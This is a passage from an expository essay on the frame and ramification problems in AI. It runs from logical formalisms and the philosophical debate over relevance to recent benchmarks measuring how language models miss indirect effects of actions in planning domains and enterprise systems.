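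Intermediate states can also mislead, because some of them never occur. Thielscher gives the example of a bowl of soup on a table. If one side of the table is in the air and the other is not, the soup spills and stains the tablecloth. If two people lift both sides at once, the soup should stay in the bowl. The direct effects of lifting are that neither side is on the ground. If we apply the relationships one at a time, we first conclude that the left side is in the air. The right side is not yet listed as in the air, so we can wrongly derive a stain.

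The state with only one side in the air is a stage in our calculation. A side of the table is in the air as soon as it leaves the ground, but spilling takes a moment. Thielscher therefore divides constraints into *steady* ones, which can't fail even for an instant, and *stabilizing* ones, which can fail briefly after an action. We first apply all the relationships that come from steady constraints, then one from a stabilizing constraint, then the steady ones again, and so on. Both sides of the table are now in the air before we consider any spill. In the circuit, all the constraints are stabilizing, so the flash of light is still possible.

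An alternative is to specify how long each effect takes, but people often do not know this, and Thielscher thinks most everyday reasoning does not need it. Distinguishing between no delay and some delay is enough for these examples, but not for deciding whether the detector in the circuit will catch the flash, which depends on the relay's speed.

The modeller must also decide when to stop deriving indirect effects. In Thielscher's example, flipping a switch turns off a light, someone in the dark runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television, and the television implodes and sets off the fire alarm. He informally suggests that one step should include everything that happens until somebody has a chance to act again. Someone quick enough could catch the chair and prevent the rest, so the chair's fall belongs to the next step. For delete(v1), the loss of both items and the site belongs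 to the same step as the deletion, but the orders cancelled over the following days belong to later steps.

### Gear wheels that start by themselves

Causal laws can form a cycle. Strass and Thielscher's *A general first-order solution to the ramification problem with cycles* uses an example by Marc Denecker and colleagues with two interlocking gear wheels. If either wheel starts turning, the other does too, and if either stops, so does the other. Suppose both wheels are still and the only action is to wait.

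A forecaster might write an "if and only if" axiom for each wheel, under which the wheel changes exactly when the action changes it directly or the other wheel has changed. These axioms allow a world in which both wheels start turning during the wait, each because of the other. This satisfies the axioms because each change has a cause.

The same mistake could falsely reassure the operators of two programs that restart each other. If both programs were stopped, the axioms would not rule out both restarting on their own.

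McCain and Turner's definition already rules out two wheels starting to turn with only each other as the cause. If both wheels turn in the candidate next state but neither turned in the old state, the two states share no facts about the wheels, and without such a fact we can't derive that either wheel turns. Thielscher's causal relationships also rule it out, because each applies only after some change has happened. The difficulty arises when we translate causal laws into ordinary axioms, because classical logic cannot express in general that a chain of causes must begin somewhere.

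Strass and Thielscher solve it with *loop formulas*, an idea from logic programming. A program finds each group of fluents that can cause one another's changes. The axioms then state that the group keeps its values unless the action directly changes a member or something outside the group changes one through a causal law. Waiting does neither, so the wheels stay still. Turning the first wheel directly changes a member of the group, so the second wheel turns as well.

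They proved that their axioms predict exactly the states that their causal laws allow. However, they had to restrict how laws can use variables, and the number of loops can grow exponentially. Their laws also refer only to the start and end of an action, so they don't directly handle an electric current that flows just long enough to blow a fuse. The flash of light raised the same problem. A forecaster therefore has to know whether cycles or brief intermediate events matter more in the system.

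### Compiling causal laws

Many planning programs accept only complete lists of effects or successor state axioms. A modeller can still write causal laws and have a program translate them into one of these forms.

In McIlraith's translation, the modeller indicates the direction of causation by writing the affected fluent on the right of a constraint's arrow. For example, one constraint in a model of a power plant is that water enters a tank if the power supply and the pump are working normally and the pump is on. When someone turns the pump on, minimal change allows three results: water enters the tank, the power supply breaks, or the pump breaks. Reading the arrow as the direction of causation allows only the first.

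For the storage system, we can leave out every action except deletion. The translation first gives axioms that refer to other fluents after the action:

- Available(x, do(a,s)) ≡ Available(x,s) ∧ ¬∃v (On(x,v,do(a,s)) ∧ ¬Exists(v,do(a,s)))
- SiteUp(do(a,s)) ≡ SiteUp(s) ∧ Available(d,do(a,s))

Then we substitute. A volume is missing afterwards if it was missing before or the action deleted it, and deletion doesn't change an item's assigned place. Since no available item was on a missing volume before, the axiom for Available reduces to the one that the modeller had to work out by hand for Reiter's basic method, by which an available item stays available unless the action deletes the volume it is on. Substituting this into the axiom for SiteUp gives:

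SiteUp(do(a,s)) ≡ SiteUp(s) ∧ ¬∃v (a = delete(v) ∧ On(d,v,s))

The substitution ends because SiteUp depends on Available, Available depends on Exists and On, and these dependencies form no cycle. A cycle would make the substitution go on forever, so McIlraith excludes cycles. The final axioms can become very long, in which case McIlraith recommends stopping at the intermediate ones.

The translation also needs the completeness assumption, for indirect causes as well as direct ones. McIlraith considers this reasonable for industrial equipment with a fixed number of parts in a controlled environment. It is less reasonable for a company's storage system, where any team may attach a new program to the database.

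*Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* describes Lin's translator, which turns causal laws into both successor state axioms and STRIPS-style lists. Lin's motivating example is a large C program in which many pointers can refer to the same memory location. Listing what a change to one pointer does to all the others is hard, but the law is short: pointers to the same location have the same value.

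Lin also tested the translator on a standard planning exercise in which a monkey can carry a banana, a knife and a glass. In a version from a public collection of planning problems, the hand-written description of walking changed only the monkey's location, so a planner using it could never get the banana from one place to another. R1 made the same mistake with the wagon and the bomb. Lin gave the translator the law that if the monkey has the banana, the banana is where the monkey is, and the translator added the banana's movement to the effects of walking.

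The exercise had 27 actions and 26 fluents, and the translation took eight seconds on a 1 GHz computer. About 90 per cent of that time went into effects that depend on circumstances, such as whether the monkey has the banana. This part is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The translator also needs a finite list of objects, and the modeller has to write out each action's preconditions in full. Cyclic laws can leave an effect undetermined. For example, if the only law is that p causes p, and p is false, the resulting axioms leave open whether p becomes true.

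Planners that can work with derived facts directly avoid some of this. PDDL, a widely used language for describing planning problems, lets a modeller define a fact by rules from other facts, and the planner recomputes it in every state. In *In Defense of PDDL Axioms*, Sylvie Thiébaux, Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel (2005) proved that no general method can remove such rules by rewriting the problem while keeping the growth of both the description and the plans polynomial. In the worst cases, either the description becomes enormous or the plans need a great many extra steps to keep the derived facts up to date. Their experiments also favoured building the rules into the planner. Someone reviewing a plan therefore has reason to ask for the original rules, since the rewritten version may be far harder to read.

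### Structural causal models

Judea Pearl's *structural causal models*, which he presents in *Causality* (2000), use equations instead of rules. Each variable has one equation, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and a background variable U. The background variable stands for all the influences that the model doesn't list. If d and b have their places on v1 throughout, the storage system has four equations:

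- Exists(v1) = U₁
- Available(d) = Exists(v1) ∧ U₂
- Available(b) = Exists(v1) ∧ U₃
- SiteUp = Available(d) ∧ U₄

All four fluents are true at the start, so all the background variables must be true. To predict the effects of the deletion, we replace the first equation with Exists(v1) = false and leave the others unchanged. Both items then become unavailable and the site goes down.

Like a causal law, an equation works in only one direction. If someone corrupts d, we replace the equation for Available(d) with Available(d) = false, and the site goes down, but v1 and b are unaffected. If an operator instead finds d unreadable, no equation changes, and the explanation may be that v1 is gone, in which case b is gone too. So d's being unavailable is evidence that the backup is gone when we observe it, but not when we cause it. McCain describes a similar confusion in decision theory. If a gene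 caused both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, smoking would be evidence of cancer, but quitting would not make cancer less likely.

Simple equations like these don't represent persistence. If an operator creates an empty volume called v1 after the deletion, Exists(v1) becomes true again while U₂ is still true, so the database is restored in the model. To avoid this, the modeller has to give each fluent a separate variable for each moment and let the fluent's equation refer to its earlier value. The resulting equation is very close to a successor state axiom.

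Thielscher compared causal relationships with an earlier version of Pearl's approach, based on networks without cycles. The switches connected by a spring don't fit into such a network, because each can move the other. The flash of light doesn't fit either, because the network determines whether the light is on before it determines the detector's state.

Background variables improve on a closed list of causes because they allow for unlisted influences. A website can go down even though its database is available, and U₄ accounts for this in the model. But the forecast assumes that the action does not change the background variables. Suppose a second website has its licence file on v1, but the model omits this dependence. The second site's equation contains only a background variable, so the model predicts that the site will stay up after the deletion. Researchers who estimate such models from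 data usually also assume that the background variables are independent of one another, or mark the pairs that may have a common cause. Both approaches require some knowledge of the unlisted influences.

### Where the laws come from

All of these methods require someone to specify the direction of causation. Lin, like McCain and Turner, puts it in the laws, McIlraith in the arrows of the constraints, Thielscher in the list of influences, and Pearl in the equations. Thielscher's procedure can derive many causal relationships from a short list of influences, but someone must still specify that a volume affects the items on it.

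If a modeller gets the direction of a causal law wrong, the forecast can still look sound. With the law that available items leave a deleted volume, delete(v1) has a single outcome, which violates no constraint and in which every change has a cause. Whether d and b survive depends on how the storage system works, which the operators can learn only from its documentation, its designers or a test on a volume that nobody needs.

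A missing law is harder to notice. Thielscher remarks that nobody can expect to derive an indirect effect if the system's description contains no hint of it. If the operators' model has no law connecting the licence with the website, all of these methods will predict that the site is still up after the licence expires.

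## Relevance: the philosophers' frame problem

Before anyone can write a law connecting the licence with the website, somebody has to notice that the licence matters. From 1978 onwards, philosophers asked how people notice such things and whether a machine could do the same. They called this the frame problem too, so the name now covers three questions:

- *Writing*: how can we state what an action leaves unchanged without a frame axiom for every fact?
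- *Updating*: how can a program revise its record of the world after an action without checking every fact in the record?
- *Relevance*: how can a reasoner tell which facts bear on an action at all?

In his draft *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), McCarthy still used "the frame problem" to mean the question of how to write axioms concisely, which successor state axioms and the frame default answer. Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, distinguish the designer's view of the problem from the view inside the machine. The designer has to write concise axioms, but philosophers usually ask how the machine itself should decide which of its beliefs to revise.

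### Sleeping dogs

McDermott's "sleeping dog" strategy, which STRIPS follows when it copies facts without checking them, is an answer to the question about updating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. Its database contains the cup's location, the room temperature, the date, the colour of the teapot and much else. A simple robot could check every entry after every movement, but a robot that knew as much as a person does would have to go through an enormous database each time it turned a motor. With McDermott's strategy, it changes only the cup's location and the cupboard's contents, and doesn't check the other entries, even if there are a million.

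Suppose a spoon was in the cup. The spoon has left the cupboard too, but the robot's goal did not involve a spoon, so its database still places the spoon in the cupboard. STRIPS makes the same mistake when it leaves d available after the deletion of v1. One remedy is to record only that the spoon is in the cup, which is still true after the move, and have the robot work out the spoon's location when it needs the spoon. Another is to add a causal law that things in a container move with it, together with a list of what each container holds. The robot then updates the locations of only the things in this cup.

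The spoon is therefore not a serious objection to the strategy. A harder case would be a cup that had been keeping a stack of saucers from sliding. If no law connects the cup with the saucers, the robot moves the cup and leaves the saucers' entry unchanged, though it is now wrong. McDermott's strategy lets the robot skip checking unchanged facts only if it can already determine which facts have changed. The philosophers ask how the robot could ever know that it had revised everything it needed to.

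Telling the robot to consider only relevant facts does not help, because relevance depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now clear.

### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), and later works, that computation over sentences can't explain how people judge relevance. He thought perception was easier to explain, because each perceptual system uses a restricted stock of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length go on looking unequal even to somebody who has measured them. Deciding what to believe or do has no such restriction, since people can draw on anything they know. The argument goes roughly as follows:

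1. Any fact may bear on any action.
2. Whether a fact does bear on an action depends on what else the reasoner believes.
3. A program that reasons with sentences responds only to the local features of each sentence, meaning which symbols it contains and in what order.
4. So the program can't read relevance off the sentences one at a time. It would have to compare each with all the others, which would take far too long.

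People judge relevance quickly and fairly well, so Fodor concluded that they must do it in some other way.

Exceptions to the first premise are hard to find. Dietrich and Fields point out that when biologists rediscovered Mendel's work on heredity, they took it for a rival to Darwin's theory of evolution, though it is now part of the explanation of how evolution works. In the storage system, suppose an outside firm also keeps a copy of d but deletes the copies of customers who don't pay. An unpaid invoice may then determine whether deleting v1 is a nuisance or a disaster, though nobody would expect to find the invoice in a list of facts about disks.

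However, this premise is only about what may matter. Fodor's conclusion also requires that people take account of everything that does matter, and they don't. In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) imagine someone planning a dinner for Granny. She likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in osso bucco, so the cook decides to make that, forgetting that she once said good veal was impossible to find. Sperber and Wilson say that people consider some of the relevant evidence they have, but never all of it. In *So how does the mind work*, Steven Pinker makes the related objection that Fodor credits common sense with what the scientific community has achieved over millennia.

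Dietrich and Fields argue that we often can't tell what was relevant until afterwards, so a reasoner would have to check every fact in the universe to be certain of missing nothing. No computer could do this, and they argue that no other physical system could either. They therefore reject Fodor's account of human reasoning and keep the idea that the mind computes. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* similarly traces his argument to a standard of rationality that nobody can meet. This seems right. People don't meet the standard that Fodor thought computers couldn't meet, although we still have to explain why people are right as often as they are.

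The second premise is true, but it doesn't follow that relevance depends on everything a person believes. The unpaid invoice matters only to someone who knows that the firm keeps a copy and what it does when customers don't pay, so its relevance depends on two beliefs. Fodor needs cases like this to be unusual, and the examples from science don't show that they are.

People usually answer the worry about time by pointing to search engines. A search engine works on local features, the words on each page, but can find any page in a collection of billions within a fraction of a second. It builds an index in advance that lists the pages on which each word appears. For the query "banana" and "mandolin", it looks up the two lists and finds the pages on both. So a program can have access to everything it has stored without going through it all.

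This reply is limited because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, somebody first had to work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant. An operator who is about to delete v1 can search every configuration file for "v1" and may find programs that everyone had forgotten. But the search will miss the unpaid invoice, and it will miss a second website that keeps its licence file on v1 if the website's settings refer to the disk by an older name.

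Richard Samuels, another philosopher, uses the example of search engines to argue that rules of thumb can often find a good share of the relevant facts with little computation. He adds that we shouldn't demand a guarantee, since people have none either. Sheldon Chow replies that limiting how much a reasoner considers doesn't ensure that it considers the right things. When such rules work well in a program, it is because the programmers have already decided what is relevant to what. Chow agrees that people don't find every relevant fact, and thinks they mostly don't try to. Samuels can answer the objection that judging relevance would take too long, but he hasn't yet explained how the rules come to be good ones.

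### When to stop thinking

Fodor also described the frame problem as an engineer's view of "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". An operator who has found three programs that depend on v1 could always look for a fourth. Failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists, unless the operator knows how thorough the search was.

Sperber and Wilson answer by defining information as more relevant the more it changes what someone believes, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. To someone with a lottery ticket, "You have won $500" is more relevant than a logical riddle with the same meaning. They suggest that when several lines of thought compete for attention, the mind gives more effort to a line that is producing results and drops one that no longer is, without having to calculate anything. They admit that such a mind would sometimes give up too early on a thought with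 great hidden potential.

An operator can apply the same principle with numbers. Suppose that another ten minutes of checking costs $20 and has a one in a thousand chance of preventing a loss of $100,000. The expected benefit is $100, so the checking is worthwhile. But the one in a thousand is an estimate of how likely the operator is to find something they haven't yet thought of, and someone who has never thought about licences has very little to base that estimate on.

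The economist Herbert Simon's theory of *bounded rationality* allows for such limits. It describes people with limited time and information as settling for a choice that is good enough, and often missing consequences they could have worked out, as beginners at chess do. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, doubts that this removes the problem of relevance. If people use a shortcut only in suitable situations, they need to know what is relevant to recognise those situations. If they use it everywhere, there is no reason to expect that the facts they ignore will be the irrelevant ones. For example, someone who always stops searching after ten minutes will miss a licence they would have found in the eleventh.

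Dennett suggests that people avoid trouble partly by remembering stories about other people's mistakes and partly by checking their progress as they go. Checking works well for moving a piano upstairs, because the movers can stop when the piano gets stuck, but less well for delete(v1), which has no halfway point at which to notice that something is wrong.

### Fridgeons and grue

The usual justification for persistence is that most things don't change when someone acts. Fodor challenged it by inventing the *fridgeon*. A particle is a fridgeon at a given time if and only if Fodor's fridge is on at that time. When he switches the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so an action that seemed to change very little changes a huge number of facts.

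Fridgeons cause no trouble for writing or updating. A single definition covers all of them:

Fridgeon(x,s) ≡ Particle(x) ∧ FridgeOn(s)

A program can store whether the fridge is on, update that one entry, and work out whether a particle is a fridgeon if asked. But fridgeons undermine the justification for assuming that most things stay the same, because whether they do depends on which things we count.

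The same happens in the storage system. Deleting v1 changes four of the six fluents. If we add 2,000 facts about other volumes, the same deletion changes about 0.2 per cent of the total. If we then add, for each of 1,000 files elsewhere, the fact that it exists at the same time as v1, the deletion changes about a third.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had made a similar point about generalising from experience, using the word *grue*. Before a certain time t, a thing is grue if it is green; after t, it is grue if it is blue. Every emerald examined before t is green, and therefore grue. The evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds will be blue after t.

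Grue is a worse problem for persistence than fridgeons are, because it leads to a false prediction, while fridgeons only add to the number of true changes. An emerald that is green before t and that nobody touches will still be green after t if green is a fluent that persists. But if grue is a fluent that persists, the emerald will still be grue after t, so it will have turned blue without any cause.

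Operators can run into a mild version of this with the licence. If the model has the fluent "the licence is valid", persistence predicts that it will be valid next year, but if the fluent is "the licence ends on 31 December", persistence predicts that it won't be. Both fluents are ordinary and true today.

Sperber and Wilson explain that nobody uses a concept like fridgeon because nothing else follows from concluding that a particle is one. By contrast, if you learn that some food is refrigerated, you can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and these facts have consequences of their own. Sperber and Wilson concede that a concept can have many consequences and still be useless for prediction, as in astrology, and they attribute successful prediction mostly to theories of causes that are roughly true. Their explanation works better for fridgeon than for grue, since a good deal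 follows from a thing's colour. It does suggest that we should choose a model's fluents to be ones that stay the same unless something causes them to change, but to do that we already need to know something about the causes.

### Did the philosophers change the subject?

Hayes retorted that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Lormand reports in *Frame Problem* (1998) that Hayes and McDermott both considered the philosophers' questions unconnected with the original frame problem. Lormand had already argued in *Framing the frame problem* (1990) that the philosophers' problems resembled the original only superficially, and that slight variations on familiar AI methods would easily solve them.

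Dennett apologised to McCarthy and Hayes for taking over the name "frame problem". In his defence, he argued that solving the narrow problem may only move the difficulty to another part of planning, in which case the name should move with it. He called it "a new, deep epistemological problem" that generations of philosophers had missed because, he thought, they explained thinking by the meanings of ideas. Suppose a child's parents spank her whenever she takes a cookie. David Hume would say that she comes to connect cookies with pain and so leaves them alone. But this doesn't explain why the idea of pain stops her hand instead of causing her to recite a poem, and people who build a robot need that explanation.

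Some philosophers doubted that the problem was new. James Fetzer regarded it as a case of the problem of induction, the problem of justifying conclusions about the future. Dennett replies that solving induction would not be enough. He imagines that R1D1, the robot that was still proving irrelevant consequences when the bomb went off, has solved induction and knows the correct probability of everything. It knows that the wheels will make a noise with probability 0.7864, that there will be no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997, but it still has to find the fact about the bomb before the bomb explodes.

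This reply seems sound. The operators' company may have a document that lists the location of every licence file, and the deletion can still bring down a website because nobody thought to open the document. The problem here is using knowledge, not acquiring it. The designers also cannot solve it by adding axioms about what is relevant. Marvin Minsky observed, in a passage Dennett quotes, that every new axiom in a deductive system allows more conclusions. The system would still derive all the irrelevant conclusions, and would also derive that they were irrelevant.

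Hayes and McDermott were right that none of this casts doubt on the solutions to the question about writing. But relevance and writing are more closely connected than Lormand allows. When a modeller lists the causes of a change for one of Reiter's axioms, each entry is a judgement about relevance. The axioms can be short because the modeller has already made these judgements, so the difficulty did move elsewhere, as Dennett suspected it might. Dietrich (2020) puts the frame problem alongside Zeno's paradoxes as a philosophical problem that a science wrongly claims to have solved. His claim is reasonable if the frame problem is about relevance, but not if it is about writing.

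### Contexts within contexts

Minsky had proposed that programs store descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, with a list of the facts that normally matter in each. Confusingly, he called these descriptions "frames". Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, objects that a program can't use the birthday frame until it has recognised the party. To do that, it has to know which features of the scene matter, which takes another frame, and so on without end. In an earlier example, which Wheeler quotes, a program has to recognise two dots in a picture as eyes. It must first recognise a face, which requires separating hair from shadows. For that, it needs to know it is looking at a domestic scene, where faces are likely, and not at the weather.

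The regress stops if something simple can trigger the right response without a prior decision about what matters. Wheeler finds an example in Barbara Webb's robotic model of how a female cricket finds a mate. When a male sings, the cricket's eardrum on the nearer side vibrates more strongly, and she moves towards that side. Two nerve cells connect her ears to her legs, and their activity dies away at a rate that fits the rhythm of the male's song, so sounds with a different rhythm don't make her move. She doesn't have to sort through the sounds around her and label one relevant, because the mechanism works only in the situation for which it evolved.

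Dreyfus said that Rodney Brooks's robots, which react directly to their sensors, "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they respond only to fixed features of their surroundings. Wheeler partly agrees. He thinks special-purpose mechanisms could explain how an animal or robot acts sensibly within one context, but not how it copes with an unlimited number of new ones. He suggests that networks whose parts continually change how the other parts work could explain this second ability. In one kind, called GasNets, simulated chemicals spread through the network and alter how its units respond. Researchers have used simulated evolution to design small GasNets for simple homing and discrimination tasks. Wheeler calls the evidence that such networks could explain adaptation to new contexts "far from decisive", which is fair, given how simple those tasks are.

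A storage system can have mechanisms like the cricket's. For example, it could refuse to delete any volume that a program has written to in the past hour. This rule works without anyone judging what is relevant, and it would have protected v1 as long as the website was in use. It would not protect a volume containing a licence file that a program reads once a year.

Dreyfus's own account of relevance starts from learning. A city looks different to someone who has learned to get around it, because experience has changed what stands out, and that person doesn't consult a list of facts about it. He complained that Brooks's robots and a game-playing program by Philip Agre left out this kind of learning. Their designers had decided in advance everything that could matter.

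### Learned systems

A neural network learns from examples, by adjusting a large set of numbers until its outputs improve. Nobody gives it a list of what is relevant to what, but some philosophers, including Samuels, have argued that the problem of relevance arises for such networks too.

Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, gives a reason to doubt that computation alone could solve the frame problem. People follow the rule that you should bring something when a colleague invites you to dinner. The invitation may come by email or in conversation, and you may bring wine, flowers or a toy for a child. In another situation, the same words could be a request for advice on how to invite somebody else, and the same bottle of wine could be one you bought for yourself. The rule depends on what the words and objects mean in the situation, and Miracchi argues that no rule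 about their physical form would cover the same cases. A system that relies on form instead of meaning will therefore work only under controlled conditions.

Miracchi doesn't conclude that the problem is insoluble. An animal keeps its temperature steady through several mechanisms, and if one fails, others usually make up for it. She suggests that a machine's computing, body and surroundings might similarly work together to make it sensitive to meaning, even though its computing alone would not. She recommends starting with simple robots and gradually extending what they can do.

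As evidence, Miracchi noted that deep neural networks did not readily transfer to new problems. That was reasonable in 2020, but language models have made it out of date. They can usually tell an invitation from a request for advice about one, and a single model can write letters, programs and mathematical proofs. They do this by processing numbers, without a body. Miracchi may still be right that nobody could write a rule about form that covers every invitation, but it no longer follows that a system that works on form must be brittle. She could reply that language models only imitate an understanding of meaning. That may matter for a theory of mind, but not to an operator who only cares whether a forecast is correct.

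Fodor's argument also doesn't apply to language models, because they don't reason with stored sentences in the way he described. Most of them divide a text into small pieces and repeatedly compute, in a way learned during training, how much weight to give the earlier pieces when processing each one. Any fact in the text can therefore affect whatever comes after it, and the model doesn't need a separate step for labeling facts as relevant or irrelevant, which is where Dennett's third robot got stuck. The model still goes through the whole text, but a computer can do the arithmetic fast enough. Fodor could still be right about programs that reason with sentences, but language models show that a machine can judge relevance reasonably well by other means.

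But the weights cover only the text in the model's input. For anything else, the model has to rely on its training, which is unlikely to have included where one company keeps its licence files. A model that can search the company's documents could find out, but it would first have to pick licences as something to search for, as somebody had to think of bananas and mandolins. Hamlet's problem remains too. If the model's forecast for delete(v1) doesn't mention the licence, the operators can't tell from it alone whether the model checked the licence and found no problem or never checked it.

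## Frame and ramification errors in language models

A logical model of the storage system predicts the site's outage only if somebody has written that the site needs the database. A language model doesn't need anyone to write this, because it learns from its training text that websites usually need databases, that deleting a disk also deletes its files, and that painting a wall doesn't move the furniture. This saves the modeller a lot of work, which is why learning looks like an answer to Fodor's worry about relevance.

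STRIPS copies every fact that an action's description doesn't mention, so it can miss a change but won't invent one unless the description is wrong. A language model generates its whole forecast afresh, so it can make both mistakes. A reviewer also can't read through a language model's causal laws to look for a missing one, so the practical way to find the gaps is to compare its forecasts with what actually happens.

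### Eight planning domains

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) uses eight domains from an international planning competition, including stacking blocks and moving crates by truck. Each question gives a starting state and up to 19 actions, and might then ask for all the facts that are true of one object. A logic program computes the right answer.

For some of the questions, Handa and colleagues added fluents that change only indirectly. A block is "clear" if no other block is on it, and "stable" if it is clear and on the table. Lifting one block off another can therefore make the lower block stable, although the description of lifting doesn't mention stability. Some of the added fluents depend on others through four levels.

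The next table shows the scores of two OpenAI models on these ramification questions.

| Actions | GPT-4o, free answer | o1-preview, free answer | GPT-4o, true or false | o1-preview, true or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 81% | 86% |
| 10 | 0% | 23% | 57% | 79% |
| 19 | 0% | 8% | 57% | 71% |

Across all lengths, o1-preview got 18.4 per cent of the free answers right. Both models date from 2024 and newer ones have long since overtaken them, so these scores are out of date.

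They also rest on very few questions. One of o1-preview's scores is 20 per cent, with a standard error of 17.89 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / n), which is 0.1789 if n is 5, so the model got one of five questions right. By the same calculation, many other combinations of length and question type had five to seven questions, and one had three. The overall 18.4 per cent is seven right answers out of 38. The apparent collapse between 10 and 19 actions is a fall from three right answers out of 13 to one.

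The difference between the two formats is more informative. A true-or-false question names the fluent, and guessing is right half the time. GPT-4o's 57 per cent (12 out of 21) is barely better. For a free answer, the model has to identify each fluent itself, and leaving one out can make the whole answer wrong. An operator who asks "Will the site still be up after delete(v1)?" has already thought of the site. Somebody approving a plan needs an answer to the harder question, "What will delete(v1) change?"

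Handa and colleagues found that many of GPT-4o's free answers never mentioned the added fluents, although the prompt defined them. They suspect that the model had met these public domains, such as blocks world, in training and repeated the effects it had memorised instead of following the prompt's description. By contrast, o1-preview found most of the added fluents but often made mistakes on the false ones and left some out of its final answers.

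The models also made frame errors. Facts that no action can change, such as which locations are connected, are the easy ones in a logic with a persistence rule. But on the ordinary questions, the models' accuracy about these facts fell as the sequences grew longer, while their accuracy about directly changed facts stayed steady.

### Updating the state one action at a time

In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) tried to reduce such errors by splitting the task into steps. A language model first extracts the starting state, the list of actions and the question. Then, in a separate call for each action, it checks whether the action is possible and writes out the new state of every object. Finally, it answers the question from the last state.

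This often helped greatly. On questions about effects in the Mystery domain, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 45.5 to 91.3 per cent. On questions about the whole state in Depots, the domain with crates and trucks, it rose from 73.7 to 94.7 per cent. But in Visitall, where a robot moves around a grid, GPT-4o's accuracy on whole-state questions fell from 80 to 53.3 per cent. Wu and Liu attribute this to the long list of connections between locations, which makes the state hard to extract and update. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did worse with the method on all four types of question in Depots.

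ProRAC resembles STRIPS, except that STRIPS copies unchanged facts mechanically, while in ProRAC a language model has to reproduce them. Suppose a state has 100 facts and the model gets an average of one in a thousand wrong. Over 19 actions it writes 1,900 facts, and the chance of at least one error is about 85 per cent. A mistake in an early state can also carry over into every later state.

Wu and Liu sorted the wrong answers and found all three of the classical problems:

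- *Frame*: objects that had nothing to do with an action changed, or objects that should have changed stayed the same.
- *Ramification*: after moving the top block of a stack to the table, the model recorded that this block was clear but missed that the block underneath was now clear too.
- *Qualification*: the model added preconditions of its own and concluded that a possible action was impossible.

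Wu and Liu tested ProRAC on four ordinary types of question and report no results for the added ramification questions. ProRAC's gains therefore don't show that it would have done better on "stable" and the other added fluents. Wu and Liu also found errors in the benchmark's answer key and corrected those they noticed. In a group of five questions, one wrong label can change a score by 20 percentage points.

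### Rules that differ from company to company

It is harder to learn how business software behaves than how blocks behave, because each company adds its own rules. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a test version of ServiceNow, a platform where companies manage equipment, user accounts and technical problems. The test version contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows that run automatically when certain records change.

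In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to a user whose security clearance is high enough for both. The first assignment brings the user's total above three, which triggers a hidden workflow that lowers the user's clearance. The second piece now requires a higher clearance than the user has. The agent receives a success message for each assignment and no sign of the violation.

Gupta and colleagues gave 50 tasks with such traps to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models completed 22 to 38 per cent of the tasks, but only 2 to 8 per cent (one to four tasks) without breaking a constraint. When they could also see a log of every database change, they completed 14 to 30 per cent without a violation. In a separate forecasting test, the models consistently predicted too few changes. In one logged example, a single action made 88 changes in four tables.

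In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) examined whether models miss such effects because they can't derive them or because they don't have the rules. They invented database tables that no model could have seen in training, and wrote chains of three to seven rules that a single action sets off. Their score penalises both missed and invented changes, because it divides the number of correctly predicted changes by the number of changes that were predicted, real or both. For delete(v1), which changes four fluents, a forecast that lists only v1 disappearing scores 1/4. A forecast that lists all four changes but also wrongly predicts that the backup moves scores 4/5.

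The table shows how well GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 predict which fields change, regardless of whether they get the new values right.

| Kind of change | Without the rules | Model looks up the rules | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the table the action works on | 56–58% | 63–66% | 63–68% |
| In other tables, through business rules | 0–4% | 62–65% | 64–69% |

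The models predicted almost none of the indirect changes without the rules, but when given the rules, they predicted them about as well as the changes listed in the action's own table. Most of the failure therefore came from the missing rules, which fits Thielscher's remark that nobody can derive an indirect effect that the description doesn't hint at.

Even with every relevant rule in the prompt, the four models scored only 38 to 42 per cent on the benchmark as a whole when the new values also had to be right. In the two chains of rules that Nair and colleagues examined closely, the models predicted 75 to 85 per cent of the changes made by the first two rules but only 4 to 11 per cent of those made by rules late in the chain. They also tended to miss new records. A rule that creates a record fills in 7 to 12 fields at once, and the models predicted at most three of these or left out the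 record altogether.

Training on examples helped mainly with systems like those in the examples. After training on recorded changes from simulated companies, the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 91.6 per cent on similar systems it had not seen. On the invented tables, its score rose only from 38 to 41 per cent, although it had the relevant rules in both tests.

### Choosing what matters on the way to the library

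A model that looks up rules has to decide which ones to look for. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test this kind of judgement with a single prompt. The model plays a city guide directing someone to the library. It receives ten facts, including a broken-down car, blooming mimosa, delayed trains and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, and must separate those that affect the route from those it can ignore. It then has to adapt the route to a closed path and an extra trip to a museum.

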